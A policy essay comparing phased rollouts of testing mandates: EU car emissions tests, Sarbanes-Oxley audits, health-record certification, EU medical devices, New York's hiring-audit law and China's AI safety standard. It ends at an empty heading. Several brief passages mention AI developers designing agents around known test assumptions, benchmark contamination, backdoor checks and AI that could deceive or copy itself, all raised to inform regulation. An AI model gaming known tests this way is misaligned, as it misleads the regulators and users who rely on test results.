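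Before the second deadline, manufacturers and dealers rushed to register cars that had passed only the old test. Compared with a year earlier, EU registrations were 31 per cent higher in August 2018 and 23 per cent lower in September. The timetable caused this swing, just as the timetable of gradual price reform caused the shortages that van Wijnbergen described.

The single year between the two stages also left little time to learn from the first. New models approved under the new test were only just reaching drivers, and cars did not yet have to carry fuel meters. ICCT had warned in 2016 that the WLTP would have its own shortcomings and recommended that independent bodies test randomly chosen production cars and that the EU also test CO₂ emissions on the road.

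### Readings from ordinary cars

Since 2021 every new car with an engine has had to carry a meter that records the total fuel used and distance driven. Garages read the meter during a service, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Inspectors have also collected readings since 2023. The European Environment Agency publishes the data, and its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

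The European Commission analysed readings from 617,194 cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7 per cent more CO₂ than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1 per cent more; the average across both was 21.2 per cent. The gap under the old test had been around 40 per cent, so the Commission concluded that the new test had roughly halved it. ICCT had predicted in 2016 that a gap of about 30 per cent would remain in 2020.

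These readings came from only 7 per cent of the cars registered that year. Ford and Mercedes-Benz supplied more than 40 per cent of the readings, and the petrol and diesel cars in the sample were about 7 per cent heavier than average. But Díaz and colleagues had readings from 3.9 million cars registered in 2021 and found a similar gap of 18 per cent for cars other than plug-in hybrids. The gap rose to 19 per cent for cars registered in 2023, although that figure comes from a smaller share of the fleet.

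Manufacturers install the meters and have collected most of the data, so the meters are not a fully independent check. Díaz and colleagues therefore compared them with records that German drivers had entered on a website. Those records showed a smaller gap, of 11 to 12 per cent, that was also growing slowly. Drivers gain nothing by making a manufacturer's figures look good, so the meter data are more credible because the drivers' records show the same trend.

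### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from a socket and an engine for when the battery runs down. On the road, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 139 grams of CO₂ per km, 3.5 times their official average of 40. They emitted only 23 per cent less CO₂ than ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

Most of this error comes from one assumption. The laboratory measures a plug-in hybrid in battery mode and in engine mode, and then combines the results using a "utility factor", U, the share of its distance that regulators expect the car to cover in battery mode. LeRaffl (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, gives the formula in *Good on Paper*:

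official CO₂ = U × (CO₂ in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (CO₂ in engine mode).

Regulators had assumed that plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2023 would cover 84 per cent of their distance in battery mode, but the meters showed 27 per cent, according to *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E). Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams of CO₂ per km in engine mode. Its official figure is then 0.16 × 160 = 26 grams per km, while its actual emissions are 0.73 × 160 = 117 grams, or 4.6 times as much. Real plug-in hybrids also emit CO₂ in battery mode, 68 grams per km by T&E's estimate, because many of their electric motors are too weak to manage without help from the engine.

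The assumption was poor from the start because officials had too little data on plug-in hybrids when they developed the utility factors, and used old data on conventional cars instead (T&E, 2022). It later became worse. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per km on the road, six times the official 24. Official emissions had fallen by 40 per cent since 2021, while actual emissions had risen slightly.

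The utility factor rises with a car's electric range, so a manufacturer can lower the official emissions figure by fitting a larger battery, whether or not owners charge it. T&E's *Still smoking* attributes the widening gap largely to heavier, more powerful, longer-range models with weak electric motors. Tests of AI agents depend on similar assumptions about use, such as how many tokens a user will spend on a task, and a developer that knows these assumptions can design its agent around them.

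ICCT and Fraunhofer ISI (2022) argued that their data on almost 9,000 plug-in hybrids were enough to correct the factor immediately, without waiting years for the official meters. In 2023, the EU adopted a two-step correction. The formula that converts a car's range into an expected electric share has a distance parameter, and raising it lowers the share. The table lists the parameters and remaining gaps reported by Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, and the share that the formula gives for a car that can drive 60 km before its battery runs down.

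| Period | Parameter (km) | Expected electric share | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 | 80% | Over 300% |
| 2025–2026 | 2,200 | 49% | About 100% |
| From 2027, as planned | 4,260 | 30% | About 40% |

After the first step took effect, car makers campaigned against the second, and by June 2026 a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending it, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). On 28 November 2026, one day before the second step was to begin for new models, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to give manufacturers "temporary short-term flexibility" to invest in better cars. The Commission promises regular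 updates from real-world data after that. A committee of national officials is due to vote on 8 December, according to LeRaffl, and the European Parliament can also object.

The factor affects how much manufacturers owe in fines. For each car it registers that year, a manufacturer pays €95 for every gram by which its fleet exceeds its limit. LeRaffl calculates that a company selling a million cars and missing by five grams would owe €475 million. Sums that large are a reason to give companies notice before changing the factor, and they had known about the second step since 2023. T&E also found that companies could adapt by extending electric ranges, which offset three quarters of the rise in official emissions among models upgraded after the first step. However, the longer range lowers emissions on the road only if owners charge their cars.

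### What staging and measurement each contributed

Measurements on the road revealed each of the faults, usually years before the EU corrected them.

| Fault | Early road evidence | First correction in force |
|---|---|---|
| NEDC understated CO₂ | ICCT, 2012 | 2017 |
| Diesel cars exceeded the NOx limit | The Commission's research centre, 2011 | 2017 |
| WLTP overestimated electric driving | ICCT, 2020 | 2025, in part |

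The delay was five or six years in all three cases. People had already looked at the signal, but they could not yet get the method changed.

Phasing in the limit helped with the engineering and the politics. The RDE test at first allowed a higher multiple of the laboratory limit, which let the EU begin enforcement in 2017 with imperfect instruments and tighten the limit as they improved. Governments might have refused to apply the full limit at once, since many diesel cars then on sale would have failed it. But nobody can test whether doing so would have worked better, because the EU did not try it. The compromise also meant that until September 2019 some new diesel cars faced no binding limit on the road, and the others could emit more than twice the laboratory limit.

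Phasing in the WLTP did not expose the error in the utility factor. The test went from covering new models to covering nearly all new cars in 12 months, with the faulty assumption still in it. Splitting the correction into two steps then gave manufacturers about two more years to oppose the second. If both steps had begun in 2025, the Commission would have had to reverse a rule already in force, which is usually harder than postponing one.

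The fuel meters measured that error on a large scale. They too became compulsory in stages, for new models in 2020 and all new cars with engines in 2021, but no car could fail because of its reading. If the EU had required the meters with the WLTP in 2017, it could have measured the error while plug-in hybrids were still rare. By the first half of 2026, these cars made up 9.8 per cent of EU car sales, and far more money depended on leaving the factor alone. An AI regulator could avoid that delay by phasing in the penalties but requiring every covered developer to record from the start how people use its systems, including how many tokens they spend on long tasks. It could then compare those records with the assumptions in the official test before setting a pass mark.

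## Audits, software certification and device approval in other industries

Other industries have introduced testing mandates in different ways. US law required outside auditors to examine the financial controls of large companies first, with small ones to follow. The federal government tied the certification of medical record software to payments that changed in stages. The EU applied new rules for approving medical devices from a single date. Officials had to deal with a serious fault in each case.

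### Audits of financial controls

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second employee to approve every large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls each year. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, which in practice means testing the controls as well.

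The SEC, the US stock market regulator, phased in the auditors' part by company size. From 2004 it applied to companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million, and smaller companies were to follow. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards and inspect auditors. Its Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in 2004, set out the evaluation method.

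The standard required a lot of work from auditors. They had to give one opinion on the managers' assessment of the controls and another on the controls themselves. For each major class of transactions, such as sales or payroll, they had to follow at least one transaction from its origin to the company's accounts. They had to gather new evidence every year, and most of it had to come from their own work.

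Companies objected almost immediately. CCBJ's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance* lists their typical complaints, which were that auditors spent time on low-risk areas, refused to use other people's work and aimed for arbitrary coverage percentages. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a study of the years 2004 to 2007, in which audit fees rose by more than 50 per cent in the year a company first came under section 404(b), compared with about 8 per cent at companies already under it.

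Small companies had reason to fear the cost when their turn came to comply. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported 2006 GAO findings that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. These figures cover the whole audit, because auditors rarely bill the work on controls separately.

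In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment, directed auditors to concentrate on the areas where a serious error was most likely, and gave them more freedom to use other people's work. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Approves New Audit Standard No. 5* reported that the board wanted auditors to catch weaknesses before they led to serious errors in the accounts, and to stop doing unnecessary work. The SEC approved the new standard in July. No small company had yet been required to hire an auditor under section 404(b), so the phase-in had spared thousands of companies from audits under the first version.

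The cost of coming under the duty seems to have fallen since. GAO found a median rise in audit fees of 13 per cent, or $219,000, in the first year among 98 companies that became subject to it between 2019 and 2023. The sample does not represent all companies, and some had already paid their auditors for preparatory work the year before, so the fall from 50 per cent to 13 per cent is only a rough guide to the new standard's effect. Claims Journal reported that the SEC's accountants had also found falling costs and advised against exempting medium-sized companies.

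Not everyone agrees that the burden stayed lower. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. If the member is right, the way inspectors and auditors apply a standard can increase the work of testing even when its text stays the same.

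The fault in the first standard came to light quickly because the companies paying for it saw it on their invoices and complained. A test that is too lenient draws no such complaints. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had given 34 per cent of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. The other 66 per cent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. The study looked only at companies that had to correct their accounts, so it does not give the share of all favourable opinions that were wrong. It does show that auditors missed most of these cases in advance, and nobody had a commercial reason to complain about that.

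### The small companies that never joined

The SEC kept postponing the requirement that outside auditors check small companies' assessments of their controls. It granted no further delay when it approved the new standard in 2007, according to Compliance Week, but more delays followed. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million from the auditor's check, though their managers still have to assess the controls.

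The exemption has since grown.

| Year | Change | Companies exempted from the auditors' part |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Public float below $75 million |
| 2012 | JOBS Act | Newly listed companies with annual revenue below a limit, now $1.235 billion, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC rule | Revenue below $100 million and public float below $700 million |
| 2026 | SEC proposal | Public float below $2 billion, and all newly listed companies for five years |

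The SEC made the latest proposal in May 2026. It estimates that 80.8 per cent of about 6,000 public companies would be exempt, according to the National Law Review. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, notes in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* that about 60 per cent of the companies now subject to the duty would become exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress designed the 2012 exemption as a temporary on-ramp for new companies, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default.

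One argument for these exemptions is that the companies still under the duty would account for 93.5 per cent of the public float, so most of investors' money would still be in audited companies. Another is that part of the cost is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. In one study that GAO reviewed, companies exempted by the 2012 act put more money into research. Three of the four witnesses at a congressional hearing in 2025 mainly criticised the cost of section 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*.

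The evidence on what investors lose when companies are exempt from audits of their controls is mixed. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reprinted by GAO, show that 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies had to make a major correction to their published accounts each year, compared with 2.7 per cent of companies the next size up, whose controls were audited. The rate for newly listed exempt companies was 4.0 per cent, but young companies differ from established ones in many ways. A company whose controls nobody checks may also discover fewer of its mistakes, so a low rate of corrections can mean either good accounts or poor detection.

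A size threshold also changes how companies behave. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies that could escape section 404 by staying small with similar companies that could not. The first group invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares in outside hands, and reported more bad news and lower earnings, all of which help keep a public float under $75 million. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found similar behaviour at several regulatory thresholds, with unusually many companies just below them. They also concluded that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies.

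The biotechnology company expected crossing the line to cost $900,000 in the first year, which is 1.2 per cent of a $75 million float. A company just under the line could avoid that cost by buying back a few shares. An AI developer near a revenue or computing threshold would have a similar incentive, and might split its business in two or train a model slightly below the limit.

Staging by size gave the PCAOB three years to find and correct an expensive fault before small companies came in, but it also gave those companies six years, from 2004 to 2010, to argue for a permanent exemption. They had spent little on preparing for the auditors, so they had little to lose from a repeal. The large companies were already paying and had no obvious reason to fight for the second stage.

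Exempting small companies from financial audits leaves little of the money at risk unaudited. That reasoning does not apply as easily to AI, because a developer with modest revenue can release a model that causes a great deal of harm. If the later stages of a mandate, which would cover such developers, never take effect, nobody will have tested that model.

### Certifying medical record software

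In 2009 Congress set up a programme to move American doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic health records. The programme, described in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, paid providers that adopted certified software and made "meaningful use" of it. To get a certificate, a software company had to state that its product met the government's criteria and then pass a test by an accredited independent body.

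The programme phased in its requirements and penalties. It made the first incentive payments in 2011, required providers to do more with the software from 2014, and from 2015 cut Medicare payments to those that failed to qualify. A doctor who bought uncertified software could not claim the incentive payments, so software companies had a strong reason to pass the test from the start.

One criterion required a program to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database, so that a prescription written in one system would mean the same thing in another. According to the government's complaint, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, typed the 16 codes the test required directly into its software, and the program passed without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

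The complaint also said that the software did not accurately log what users did, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or check for drug interactions, and did not let doctors move patients' data to another vendor's product, although the rules required it. These failures could harm patients, and doctors could not tell from the certificate that they existed.

In 2017, eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million. A developer paid a further $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product. No court decided whether any of the allegations were true. The company said that it had cooperated fully and that the investigation "centered on technical certification requirements", according to a statement quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M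 to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

The whistleblower who exposed the case, Brendan Delaney, was a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, not for the vendor or the certifying body. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. The government took over the case, and Delaney received about $30 million. The complaint alleged that eClinicalWorks had hidden the shortcomings from the certifier, which may have carried out the official test exactly as instructed.

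A stronger test would have taken little extra work. Suppose the database held 1,000 drug codes and the vendor had typed in 16. If the tester had asked for one code at random, the program would have had a 98.4 per cent chance of failing (1 − 16/1,000). With two codes, the chance would have been above 99.9 per cent. The test was weak because the vendor knew the questions in advance. For an AI model, the questions have to be new as well as random, because the whole of a published question bank may be in the training data.

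In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health IT expert Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's. Both companies were accused of building a product around a known test. But researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring them on the road, and they published the results. Delaney sued eClinicalWorks in 2015. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) notes that the lawsuit stayed under seal before the settlement. For about two years, the government knew of the allegations while doctors kept relying on the certificate. Secrecy protects an investigation, but it also keeps other buyers and testers from looking for the same trick.

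The stages did not make this kind of cheating easier to find. The later stages set stricter requirements for doctors and vendors, but a vendor could still pass a harder test with prepared answers. Comparing the certificate with what the software did in a few clinics at each stage might have helped. The settlement introduced something of the kind, but only for eClinicalWorks. For five years the company had to pay an independent organisation to assess its quality controls and report to the government twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them corrected versions free of charge, and transfer their data to another vendor if they wanted to leave. The last condition eased the lock-in that can keep customers using software they know is faulty.

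### Approving medical devices in the EU

Before a manufacturer can sell a medical device in the EU, it must show that the device meets European law. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body, an organisation approved by national authorities, reviews the clinical evidence, inspects the factory and issues a certificate.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) made these reviews stricter. The EU adopted it in 2017 and applied it to new approvals from 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale for a few more years, so the new rules did not cover the whole market at once. But every manufacturer knew that its old certificates would expire, and every notified body had to qualify again under the new law before issuing certificates under it.

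Too few notified bodies had authority to apply the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). In January 2023 the European Commission counted 36. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Manufacturers that were still waiting faced a deadline of May 2024, when the remaining old certificates would lapse and their devices would have to leave the market.

The EU extended the deadline in March 2023, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. It had changed the timetable before, and it postponed the sister regulation on diagnostic tests more than once. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, from an association of regulatory professionals, says the aim was to prevent product shortages and give notified bodies and manufacturers time to catch up. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, problems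 remained even after the repeated extensions.

A single deadline creates long queues when assessors are scarce. In a hypothetical case, thirty notified bodies can each review 50 devices a year, or 1,500 in all. If 6,000 devices need a new certificate on the same day, the last one waits four years. If the law instead requires 1,500 devices a year to be recertified, the last group still gets its certificates after four years, but nobody has to queue. Staging also lets the regulator decide the order, for instance by starting with the riskiest devices, and use the first 1,500 reviews to improve the instructions for the next. With a single deadline, the order depends on which manufacturers apply first and which notified bodies take them on.

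The EU's extensions turned the single date into an improvised staged rollout. New devices had to pass the stricter review at once, while older ones stayed on sale with certificates from the system the EU had judged inadequate. Each extension also gave manufacturers some reason to expect another and to put off spending money on preparation.

The backlog was an obvious sign of a problem, but the cause was much less clear. A queue can mean that there are too few reviewers, that each review takes too long, or that manufacturers submit poor applications. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, blames a shortage of notified bodies, but also mentions unpredictable delays, high costs and inconsistent interpretation in different countries. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), an official evaluation of the rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks,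 regulatory uncertainty and delays in patients' access to devices. None of this shows whether the new reviews are better than the old ones at distinguishing safe devices from dangerous ones. That would require comparing the injuries and failures of devices approved under the two systems.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's medical device rules. It would set time limits for completing assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic*, 2025), reduce the involvement of notified bodies (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*, 2025) and end the requirement that manufacturers renew certificates every five years (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

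The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, thinks the revision goes too far. In *Medizinprodukte* (July 2026), it objected that the Commission would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members earn money from inspections, so they have an interest in keeping them, but the objection is serious. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years, and its staff hid the material before scheduled inspections. The engineers who exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat came without warning.

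The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The same day, the TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent examinations, together with exemptions from the EU AI Act, could create new risks for patients. The Parliament and the national governments must still agree on a final text.

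A shortage of assessors can damage a testing mandate by delaying the results that might show whether the method works, and by creating political pressure to cut time-consuming checks, whether or not those checks are the faulty part. AI also has few qualified auditors, so a government that plans to apply a mandate on a single date should first work out how many assessments those auditors can complete in a year.

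### Comparing the three mandates

The table measures the time to correction from the first use of the method, except for the health records, where it measures from the lawsuit because that is the first firm date.

| Mandate | Type of rollout | Fault | How it was found | Time to correction | Corrected before general use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of financial controls (US) | Staged by size of company | The audit standard required costly, unnecessary work | Companies complained about their bills | 3 years | Yes, but small companies never joined |
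| Certification of health records (US) | Staged by duty and consequence | A vendor could prepare its software for known test items | A whistleblower sued | About 2 years, for one vendor | No |
| Approval of medical devices (EU) | Single date for new approvals, with a transition for existing devices | Too few notified bodies and slow, costly reviews | Applications piled up and the EU extended deadlines | More than 5 years, and unfinished | No |

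Of the three corrections, one came before general use, and it came in a staged rollout. Three cases are too few to show how often staging works. Even if these three mandates were a random sample of all those ever introduced, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval).

The three mandates are also not a random sample. They are well known because something went wrong, so the sample leaves out mandates that ran smoothly and mandates with faults that nobody has noticed yet. The second omission matters most, because a rollout with well-hidden faults would look like a success. The mandates also differ in much more than their timetables. Companies complained that their audits involved too much work, a vendor allegedly cheated, and there were too few notified bodies. A different timetable would not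 necessarily have changed how any of these problems came to light.

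## AI testing rules that applied from a single date

New York City and China began requiring tests of AI systems in the summer of 2023, and each rule applied to everyone it covered from a single date. New York's narrow rule requires employers to find out whether their automated hiring tools select people of different sexes and races at different rates. It has been in force for more than three years, long enough for outsiders to examine the audits and the agency that enforces them. China has rewritten its test since 2023 without suspending the requirement.

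### What New York requires

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion, such as a program that ranks CVs. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The employer must also publish a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool, how, and what data it collects. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can fine an employer for each day it fails to comply.

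The audit centres on the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, relative to the rate for the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (highest selection rate of any group).

Suppose a tool picks 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants for interview. The ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, and for men it is 1. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

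A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law therefore works like a permanent report-only period, in which the city penalizes employers for missing audits but not for bad results. Because other laws still prohibit discrimination, rejected candidates can use a low published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit, so employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them.

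### What the impact ratio misses

A program that chose candidates by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every group but would be useless for hiring. The ratio is not adjusted for qualifications, so a gap could come from the tool or from differences between the applicants. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could get a perfect result. The calculation includes only people who applied, so it does not measure the effect of job advertisements that reach mostly men.

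Combining figures from different jobs can hide bias completely, as in this invented example.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 | 0.80 |
| Office | 40 of 200 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 of 300 | 90 of 300 | 1.00 |

The tool favours men for both jobs, but more women applied for the job that was easier to get, and the two effects cancel out. Small samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool selects 10 of 40 men and 7 of 40 women, the ratio is 0.70, but the difference is only three people and could easily be due to chance.

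Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits conducted under the law and wrote software to automate the calculations. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* reports the problems they found with the data requirements, the coverage of demographic groups, the impact ratio and data reliability. Both work for a company that sells such audits, so they know the method well but also have a commercial interest in changing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

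These are design faults, and a pilot using past hiring data from a few employers would probably have exposed most of them before the law took effect.

### The missing audits

The scarcity of published audits was a more obvious sign of trouble. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

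The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement (JD Supra, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). An outsider cannot tell whether an employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

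Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with poor results didn't publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in 20 of those with bad results does, the public will see 30 good audits and two bad ones. About 94 per cent of the published audits will be good, compared with 60 per cent of all audits. Readers therefore can't learn much from the published ratios about how much bias there is or how well the method detects it.

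The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it used a hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claimed. Researchers would then have known how many audits to expect.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

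DCWP had received only two complaints in those two years, partly because complaints were often misrouted. The city's operators correctly routed only three of 12 test calls from the Comptroller's staff, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Another reason is that rejected candidates often don't know that software screened them. DCWP had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

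DCWP had also examined 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems at the same companies. Cunningham and Witt add that DCWP admitted its technical knowledge was limited but did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding which tools the law covered.

Checking the same 32 companies a second time was a good test of the agency's enforcement, much like the repeat measurements at factories in Gujarat. But the Comptroller examined only whether employers had published the right documents and whether DCWP noticed if they hadn't. An employer that correctly published a ratio of 1.00, calculated as in the table above, could have satisfied both reviews. Finding a fault that this ratio misses would require a different test of the hiring tools, for instance submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's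 name.

### Stricter enforcement of the same method

DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and a research division for complex investigations, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

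The audit method appears to be unchanged. Cunningham and Witt still described the original duties in August 2026, and the proposed rules that WilmerHale discussed in November concern hidden fees and chatbots. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, which could eventually provide evidence for a revision.

New York thus meets all three conditions for exposing a fault in time, yet it does not seem to have corrected the method. There were plenty of signs of the fault, and researchers, auditors and the Comptroller all looked for them. The city could also amend its 2023 rules on the calculation without repealing the duty to audit. So far it has used its new resources for enforcement. If enforcement succeeds, many more employers and auditors will invest in the impact ratio, and the method may become entrenched. The city would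 have done better to correct the method while few employers were using it.

In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the city to settle its standards before enforcing a new set of AI bills. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) argues that businesses cannot estimate the cost of complying with rules nobody has written. The objection is fair, but settling a standard first does not make the standard valid. The formula for the impact ratio was public before enforcement began in July 2023.

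Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows New York's framework but leaves out the bias audits. Employers there will have to tell candidates about their tools, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Leaving out the audits keeps New York's method from spreading to Connecticut, but the state will not try out a better one either.

### China's changing test

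China made assessment of generative AI services compulsory before it published detailed pass marks. Its interim measures on these services took effect in August 2023. The detailed test came later and went through several versions.

| Date | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim measures | Providers of certain public services must assess their safety and file with the authorities |
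| October 2023 | Draft technical document | Proposes a detailed test |
| February 2024 | Final technical document | Sets question banks and pass rates |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Open for comment until 22 July |
| November 2025 | National standard | Takes effect, with step-by-step test procedures |

A cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China issued the technical document of February 2024. Providers filing a service were to follow its test and submit the results. Besides the question banks described earlier, the document set minimum standards for training data. A provider had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them had to be free of the 31 listed risks. For a larger sample checked by software, the minimum was 98 per cent.

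The committee then turned this document into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The pass rates stayed the same, but the standard now specifies, for each requirement, which records to examine, what to test and which results count as compliance. Question banks must now cover every language and medium that a service supports. Providers must also inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The standard no longer requires a provider building on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, or to assess its supply of chips.

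China could make these changes because it had kept the duty to assess separate from the assessment method. The interim measures require an assessment, and a standard contains the details. *GB/T 45654-2025*, a sales page for the standard, lists it as "recommended". The drafters could therefore rewrite the test without suspending the duty or asking legislators to vote again. The 2024 document allowed a provider to depart from a requirement if it could prove that its own measures were equally safe. Providers can use such a clause to try better methods or to argue for weaker ones.

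Despite revision, the 2025 standard still has a weakness that was visible in the 2024 document. A service can fail every question on one risk and still pass. The content test requires at least 2,000 questions, but only 50 on each of the 17 risks that get the most attention. A service that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 questions about promoting terrorism, and acceptable answers to everything else, would score 97.5 per cent on the full bank, where the pass mark is 90. The separate test of forbidden questions needs only 20 on each of these risks out of 500. If the service refused all the forbidden questions except those about terrorism, it would score 96 per cent and usually pass that test too, since the pass mark is 95. A minimum score for each risk would solve the problem.

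The tests also leave out some dangers the drafters had considered. The 2024 document advised providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons. None of these appears among the 31 risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice.

Outsiders can't easily find out how well the test works in practice. A provider can write its own questions, run the test and judge the answers, or pay an outside body to do so. If it does the work itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, which then goes to the authorities. Officials should have a great deal of evidence about the test from the hundreds of services on file, but a service that scored 97 per cent may have had easier questions than one that scored 91. The authorities could check this by putting one secret set of questions to every service and comparing the results with the providers'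 own scores.

The providers are well placed to notice faults, but they have little reason to report that the test is too easy. Editors at Georgetown University say in an introduction to the English translation that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, because its AI industry is fiercely competitive and changing rapidly.

China has revised its method and New York apparently has not, but the Chinese public is less likely than New York's to find out what still needs correcting.

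### South Korea's suspended fines

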